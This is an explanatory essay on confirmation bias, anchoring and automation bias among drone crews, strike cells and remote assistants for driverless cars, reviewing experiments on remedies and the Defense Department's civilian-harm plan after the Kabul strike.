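Gary Klein, a psychologist who studied fire commanders, doubts that committing quickly to a first interpretation is an error. He found that experienced commanders seldom compared options. They recognised a familiar kind of fire and acted on the first plan that seemed workable. By this argument, an investigator who calls a crew's first interpretation an anchor may be criticising the skill that makes experts fast, and a crew that reconsidered every judgement would often act too late.

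In 2009, Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who had spent decades studying errors of judgement, set out when such intuition can be trusted. The setting has to be regular enough for cues to mean the same thing each time, and people need prompt, clear feedback to learn from. A drone pilot who lands by hand has both. A strike cell gets much less feedback, since it seldom learns who was in the cars it decided not to attack. Remote assistants may see many similar scenes, but they learn from their mistakes only if somebody tells them about each one. Klein's experts also watch for signs that they have misread the situation. By his argument, a crew can reasonably form an early opinion, but not explain away every sign against it.

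### Flights on which nothing went wrong

Even an investigation that overcomes all these objections begins with an accident. Suppose that researchers examine 10,000 flights, 100 of which ended in accidents, and find that the operators set aside contrary cues in 40 of the 100. This looks like a major cause of accidents until they check the other 9,900 flights and find the same behaviour in 3,900. The accident rates are then:

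- 40 / (40 + 3,900) = 1.02 percent when the operators set aside contrary cues.
- 60 / (60 + 6,000) = 0.99 percent when they did not.

The habit was almost as common in the uneventful flights as in the accidents. If the operators who had it gave it up and their risk fell to that of the others, they would have about 39 accidents instead of 40. If the researchers had found the habit in only 900 of the uneventful flights, the accident rates would be 4.3 percent with the habit and 0.7 percent without it, and the 40 accidents would be about 34 more than expected at the lower rate.

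The first result wouldn't prove that discounting evidence is harmless, because operators may have been right to dismiss most of the cues they did. Reviewers who don't know how the flights ended might pick out the cues that were strong at the time and find that operators dismissed a strong cue in 30 of the accidents and 300 of the uneventful flights. Then 9.1 percent of flights with a dismissed strong cue would have ended in an accident, compared with 0.7 percent of the rest. Dismissing a strong cue would go with about 12 times the risk, even though dismissing cues in general made almost no difference. Researchers would still have to check whether those flights were more difficult, with more warnings and more ways to crash.

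No published study of drones or automated cars seems to include this comparison. Military video of uneventful missions is mostly secret, and civilian operators have little reason to write up a flight that went well. Remote assistance would be the easiest place to start, because each answer is a separate decision with a question, a reply and a time, and at least one company, Aurora, already records the sessions. A company could take 1,000 ordinary prompts about school buses, have reviewers judge the images without seeing the answers, and count how often assistants answered "No" when the signals were plainly flashing.

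## What reduces these errors

Nobody knows how often operators make biased decisions at work, so it isn't possible to calculate how many accidents a remedy would prevent. Experiments can only show whether a remedy reduces mistakes on a set task. Researchers have tried several remedies on pilots, military officers, or students doing a simplified version of an operator's job. Other remedies come from laboratory psychology, and no published study seems to have tested them on drone crews or remote assistants.

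### Training and team discussion

The simplest remedy is to tell operators about the bias before they start work. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Automation bias and errors* (2000), and Skitka's report for NASA gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment. In that experiment, pairs of students did no better than students working alone.

Every student or pair used a computer aid that failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The researchers told one group that they could check the aid against the gauges and the map, and told a second group that they must. They gave the third group the same order to check, but also told them that people tend to rely too much on such aids and explained how this produces omission and commission errors.

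The students who had learned about the bias followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions. Those who were only required to check followed 3.31, and those who were allowed but not required to check followed 3.84. The difference between the last two groups was too small to be reliable. Half the students saw the word "Verify" beside each instruction, but this made no difference. Teaching students about the bias therefore seems to have worked better than telling them to check.

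Training did not significantly reduce omission errors. Across the groups, students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events. A likely reason is that a wrong instruction gives the operator a cue to remember the training, while a missing announcement doesn't. Preventing omission errors probably requires a habit of scanning the gauges at set intervals, which takes attention away from other work.

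Even the trained students followed 43 percent of the wrong instructions. They did the task soon after the training, so the result can't show whether the effect would last through months of work with a reliable system. Skitka also doesn't report how often they rejected correct instructions. A student who rejected every instruction would have made no commission errors but would have lost most of the benefit of the aid.

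There is less evidence that accountability helps. It had no significant effect when Mosier and colleagues imposed it on airline pilots. Military education may help, but the comparison of West Point cadets with civilians could not separate its effect from that of skill at recognising aircraft.

Another approach is to change how a team discusses its evidence. Chia (2005), in *Countering Positive Confirmation Biases in Command Teams*, tested this on 48 graduates of Singapore's military staff college, most of them majors, in teams of four. Each team had one last drone flight, which could photograph ten squares of a 64-square map, before deciding whether to commit its forces or withdraw. The briefing encouraged the officers to believe that the map already showed all the enemy tanks. They were more likely to discover that this was wrong if they photographed squares where no tanks were marked.

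Chia scored each plan from +10, when the whole flight went to known tanks, to −10, when it all went to places where undetected tanks might be. The officers' individual plans averaged 3.78, which means about 69 percent of the flight went to known tanks. Chia took this as evidence of confirmation bias but later treats 70 percent as adequate, and by that standard the average officer had the balance about right. Officers gave more of the flight to known tanks when the tanks were near. Chia attributes this to stress, but near tanks are also more dangerous and more worth watching.

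After planning alone, the officers agreed on a team plan. Some teams saw a display of where their individual plans overlapped and differed, some saw all the plans merged into one, and some saw neither. The merged display seemed to shift teams towards looking for undetected tanks. The display of overlaps and differences seemed to move teams towards the 70 percent balance, whether they started above or below it. But Chia accepted these results at a significance threshold of 25 percent instead of the usual 5, which means that displays with no effect would produce a pattern this strong up to a quarter of the time.

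The pilot sessions may be more instructive. Without a display, dominant members swayed the discussion, and many teams kept returning to the same points. When a screen showed where members differed, teams discussed only those differences and ignored the reasons for what they agreed on. That could be dangerous, because a mistake they all shared would go unexamined. Chia also points out that these displays can only work if somebody in the team already holds another hypothesis. Nobody in the Uruzgan transcript suggested that the passengers might not be Taliban, so there would have been no difference to display.

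### What the screen shows

Operators often know only how reliable a system is overall, which gives them little help in deciding whether to believe it this time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aid identifies where ice has formed on an aircraft and is right 80 percent of the time. It is right 95 percent of the time when its readings are clear and 65 percent when they are not, and each happens equally often. A pilot thinks that there is a 25 percent chance of ice on the tail rather than the wings, and the aid reports tail ice. If the aid is equally accurate for both places, the pilot's estimate should depend on what the pilot knows about it:

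- Overall reliability only (80 percent): the chance of tail ice rises to 57 percent.
- Clear readings (95 percent): it rises to 86 percent.
- Unclear readings (65 percent): it rises to 38 percent.

A pilot who knows only the overall figure would therefore suspect tail ice more than wing ice, even when the readings are unclear and wing ice is still more likely.

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator with an aid for detecting and handling ice. Half of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the rest saw a continually updated display of its confidence. The pilots with the updated display stalled significantly less often because of ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when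 it wasn't working.

That last finding makes this some of the best evidence for any of the remedies, because failing to abandon a first response is close to what people mean by confirmation bias and anchoring in operators. The study also used experienced pilots and measured what they did rather than how much they trusted the aid. But a confidence figure is only useful if it is accurate. If software labels a shadow "rifle, 90 percent" when such labels are right half the time, the figure gives the crew a bad anchor.

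Designers can also show operators the problem without recommending a response. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* appears to report the icing experiment that Manzey and colleagues described, in which wrong advice did more damage when it included a response. The experiment had only nine pilots in each group. Wrong advice was also especially harmful when the icing was unfamiliar, so leaving out the recommendation may help most when pilots have the least experience to check it against. They would still get some benefit from a status display whenever the aid was right.

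Telling operators about false alarms has had less effect. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021), 70 people recruited at a Canadian university looked for mines in sonar images. A target recogniser drew a box around anything it classified as a mine. The researchers set it to give false alarms on either 12 or 24 percent of the images without a mine, and told half the participants which setting was in use.

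Participants who knew the recogniser's setting trusted it more. They were also about equally ready to report a mine at both settings, while the others reported mines more readily when the recogniser gave more false alarms. Being equally ready is sensible, because the setting doesn't affect how common mines are. But knowing the setting did not help participants tell mines from other objects, and it did not change their speed. With practice, participants were right 84 percent of the time without the recogniser and 81 or 82 percent with it.

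Operators also can't tell from a false-alarm rate alone what share of alarms are real, as the drone's engine alarm showed. Half the images in this experiment contained a mine, so most of the boxes were correct at both settings. That would not be true where mines are rare.

Explanations seem likely to help people spot a machine's mistakes, but they also give people more to read. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) showed recorded search missions, each about 90 seconds long, to 78 people recruited online and seven people with drone experience. On-screen messages, some of them wrong, explained why the drones had changed course, for instance because they had detected a person or flown into mist.

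When a drone mistook an object for a person, the online participants answered only 23 percent of the questions about the situation correctly, compared with 62.5 percent for a recording in which a drone correctly recognised mist. Five of the seven experts also accepted the drone's mistaken identification. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made automation bias worse, but every mission included an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether participants would have made the same mistakes without one.

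They also compared short explanations with detailed ones for two simultaneous events. Among the online participants, 64 percent understood both events with the short version and 48 percent with the detailed one. These percentages come from different recordings, each watched by about 16 people on average, so the difference is two or three people. The detail may still have made the events harder to understand, since participants complained most often that things happened too fast.

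The researchers shortened the explanations when the software was confident, to save the operator's attention for doubtful cases. But this means operators scrutinize the software's confident mistakes the least. In one recording of such a mistake, only two of the seven experts noticed that the drone was wrong about an event.

A compromise is to interrupt operators only when their trust seems misplaced. Taylor summarises a 2020 study by Okamura and Yamada in which people who received such prompts adjusted their trust better than people who received none. In practice, however, the system can't reliably detect misplaced trust when it hasn't detected its own error.

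### The order and wording of questions

Another remedy is to have operators record their own judgement before they see the system's. An image analyst might write "long object, possibly a tool" before the software's label appears. The label then can't influence that first judgement, and an investigator has a record of what the operator believed before seeing it.

Every participant in the experiments by Holbrook, Kahn and Chia answered before seeing the advice, so none of the experiments tested whether answering first reduces errors. It doesn't stop people from deferring, since Holbrook's participants still reversed most of the answers that the robot disputed. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare people who answer first with people who see the advice from the start.

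Having operators answer before they see the system's readout should weaken automation bias and anchoring on it, but could also do harm by giving them a belief of their own to defend. For example, a remote assistant who has recorded that a bus's signals are off may dismiss a correct message that they are on. A company that used this method would need to count the correct readouts its operators reject as well as the wrong ones they accept.

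Asking for reasons against the current belief has better support, though the evidence comes from other fields. In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston had people with firm views on the death penalty evaluate research about it. Asking participants whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had pointed in the opposite direction made their evaluations more even-handed, while telling them to be fair did little. In 2000, Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer gave German car experts a high or low suggested price for a used car. Asking the experts for arguments against that price reduced its influence on their own estimates.

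These results fit the theory that anchors work by bringing to mind facts that support them. A useful question for a drone crew would be specific, such as "What would we expect to see if this man worked for a charity?" The Kabul strike cell might have answered "much the same as this", which would have shown that the bags and jugs were poor evidence. However, neither experiment involved time pressure or a risk to anyone's life, and a crew that answers the question on every flight may start to recite the same reasons.

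Companies could also reword their prompts. In Austin, Waymo could have asked "What are the bus's signals doing?" and offered "flashing", "off" and "cannot tell" as answers. This would have separated the two questions in its original prompt and given operators an answer to choose when the picture was poor. Such a prompt would take little or no extra time, but no company has published a comparison of such wordings.

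Second reviewers work best when they don't know what the first reviewer concluded. Suppose two analysts each fail to notice a child in 20 percent of videos that show one. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the child in 4 percent. If the second analyst hears the first one's conclusion and adopts it half the time, both miss the child in 12 percent, so the second review prevents only half as many misses. Even reviewers who don't know each other's conclusions will share some mistakes, because the same blur can hide a child from both.

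The pairs in Skitka's study watched the same screen, used the same aid and could talk to each other, so the study did not test blind review. At Uruzgan, the analysts in Florida reached a separate conclusion about the child, but the crew and the controller dismissed it in their discussion. The person making the decision therefore needs to receive the second opinion in the reviewer's own words.

### Changes after the Kabul strike

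After the Kabul strike, the Air Force inspector general recommended a procedure to reduce confirmation bias, better information sharing between the strike cell and its supporting teams, and a better assessment of whether civilians were present, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The last two would be useful even if his finding of bias were wrong, because a timely warning also helps operators who are merely looking elsewhere.

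He added that the recommendations applied only to urgent defensive strikes in cities, because crews planning a typical counterterrorism strike collect information over days. But the extra time helps only if someone uses it to test what the crew already believes. His limit would also exclude cases like Uruzgan, a rural strike in support of troops, where a team grew more certain of a false belief over nearly four hours.

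In January 2022, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered an overhaul of how the military protects civilians, which The Washington Times (2022) linked to the Kabul strike. The Department of Defense published the resulting *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* that August. One of the plan's objectives is to reduce misidentification, and it lists confirmation bias as a cause to address.

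Under this objective, the regional and other major commands were to set up red teams, groups that look for other explanations and argue against the prevailing one. The commands were also to train people about cognitive bias before deployment and publish policies on how certain an identification must be. The Joint Staff was to standardise the terms for degrees of certainty, and the Army was to open a school for red teams.

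Standard terms might have made it harder for the team at Uruzgan to reword the report of a child. The training has some experimental support, but only from studies of students and only for commission errors. A red team is a group of people assigned to give reasons against the current belief. It could have supplied the explanation that nobody at Uruzgan suggested. But its members need time to do this, and a commander can learn to discount people whose job is to disagree.

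Another part of the plan might have helped more in Kabul, where the strike cell apparently didn't know that the Corolla was visiting an aid office. This part would add the locations and movements of humanitarian organisations to intelligence databases, and create small teams at the commands to study civilian life in an area. The department estimated that nine commands would each need two people to start these teams and four in the long term. Most of this work happens before an operation, so it adds little time to a decision.

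CERL (2025), a centre for ethics and the rule of law at the University of Pennsylvania, supported the plan but warned in March 2025 that it would not survive unless the department refocused it. CERL also acknowledged that the guidance could constrain troops unduly if people misunderstood it. In an evaluation dated 13 May 2026, the department's Inspector General examined how effectively the department, now also called the Department of War, had carried out the plan. The 2022 text records what the department intended, but doesn't show how many red teams or training courses still existed by May 2026.

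### What checking costs

Giving operators better information reduces both false alarms and misses, whereas making them more doubtful reduces false alarms but increases misses. At one setting, Knocton's mine recogniser gave false alarms on 12 percent of the images without mines and missed 22 percent of the mines. At the other, it gave false alarms on 24 percent and missed 10 percent. It made 17 mistakes per 100 images at both settings. Making a drone crew more reluctant to call anything a weapon would similarly replace some mistaken strikes with missed attackers. Clearer video, or a list of aid offices, could reduce both errors.

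The value of extra doubt depends on how common the threat is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that crews track ten attackers and 1,000 innocent drivers, and strike nine of the attackers and ten of the innocent drivers. A second reviewer then stops six of the mistaken strikes and one of the correct ones. The review is worthwhile unless missing an attacker is more than six times as bad as a mistaken strike. With 100 attackers and the same error rates, the review would stop ten correct strikes to prevent six mistaken ones.

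How long an operator should spend checking also depends on the risk of delay. The drone pilot with 17 minutes of gliding time can check the oil pressure at almost no risk, while a driver two seconds from a stationary car has to brake first and reconsider afterwards. Delaying a strike risks letting an attack happen or the target disappear. That risk changes during the operation, as it did in Kabul when new intelligence indicated that the attack would come a day later than expected, so a fixed rule about how long to check would often be wrong.

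For remote assistants, a second look mostly takes staff time. In the earlier audit example, the fleet made 10,000 requests a day and received 30 wrong answers. Spending ten more seconds on every answer would take about 28 hours of work a day. If this caught half the mistakes, preventing each one would take nearly two hours. Checking only the 1 prompt in 20 where a wrong answer could injure somebody would take about 1.4 hours a day. The car would also have to wait ten seconds longer, but in Austin it had already stopped for the bus.
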